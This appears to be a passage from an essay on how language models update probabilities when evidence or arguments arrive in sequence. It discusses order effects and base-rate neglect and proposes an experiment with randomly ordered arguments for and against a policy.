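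The order of evidence can also affect a model's beliefs when it should not. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) gave models evidence about a defendant in three rounds. Overall, the models came fairly close to Bayes' rule, but their probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. The paper attributes this to an attachment to early evidence. Base-rate neglect seems at least as good an explanation, since it would make a model give too little weight to the strong evidence it had already seen. The result is relevant to deliberation ladders, where a minor consideration often follows a major one.

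### A missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks a model's probability through a long series of alternating arguments for and against one policy. The political experiments come closest, but they supply arguments for one side at a time or record only a change of position. The experiment would be cheap, since He and colleagues spent about 1,500 dollars on their entire study.

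A better test than Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder would use new arguments about a less familiar policy, perhaps ten for and ten against, in random order. The prompt would explain this and ask for a probability after every argument. The ladder is probably in a model's training data, so the model may be able to predict which argument comes next. Its order is also fixed, and a rational listener might suspect that somebody had arranged the arguments to keep changing her mind.

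Researchers could rerun the experiment with the arguments in many different orders to separate the effect of the arguments from that of their order. After reading all twenty, a rational model should reach the same probability whatever the order, apart from noise, which researchers could measure with repeated runs. A model with base-rate neglect would give the latest arguments too much weight, so its final probability would depend on the order.
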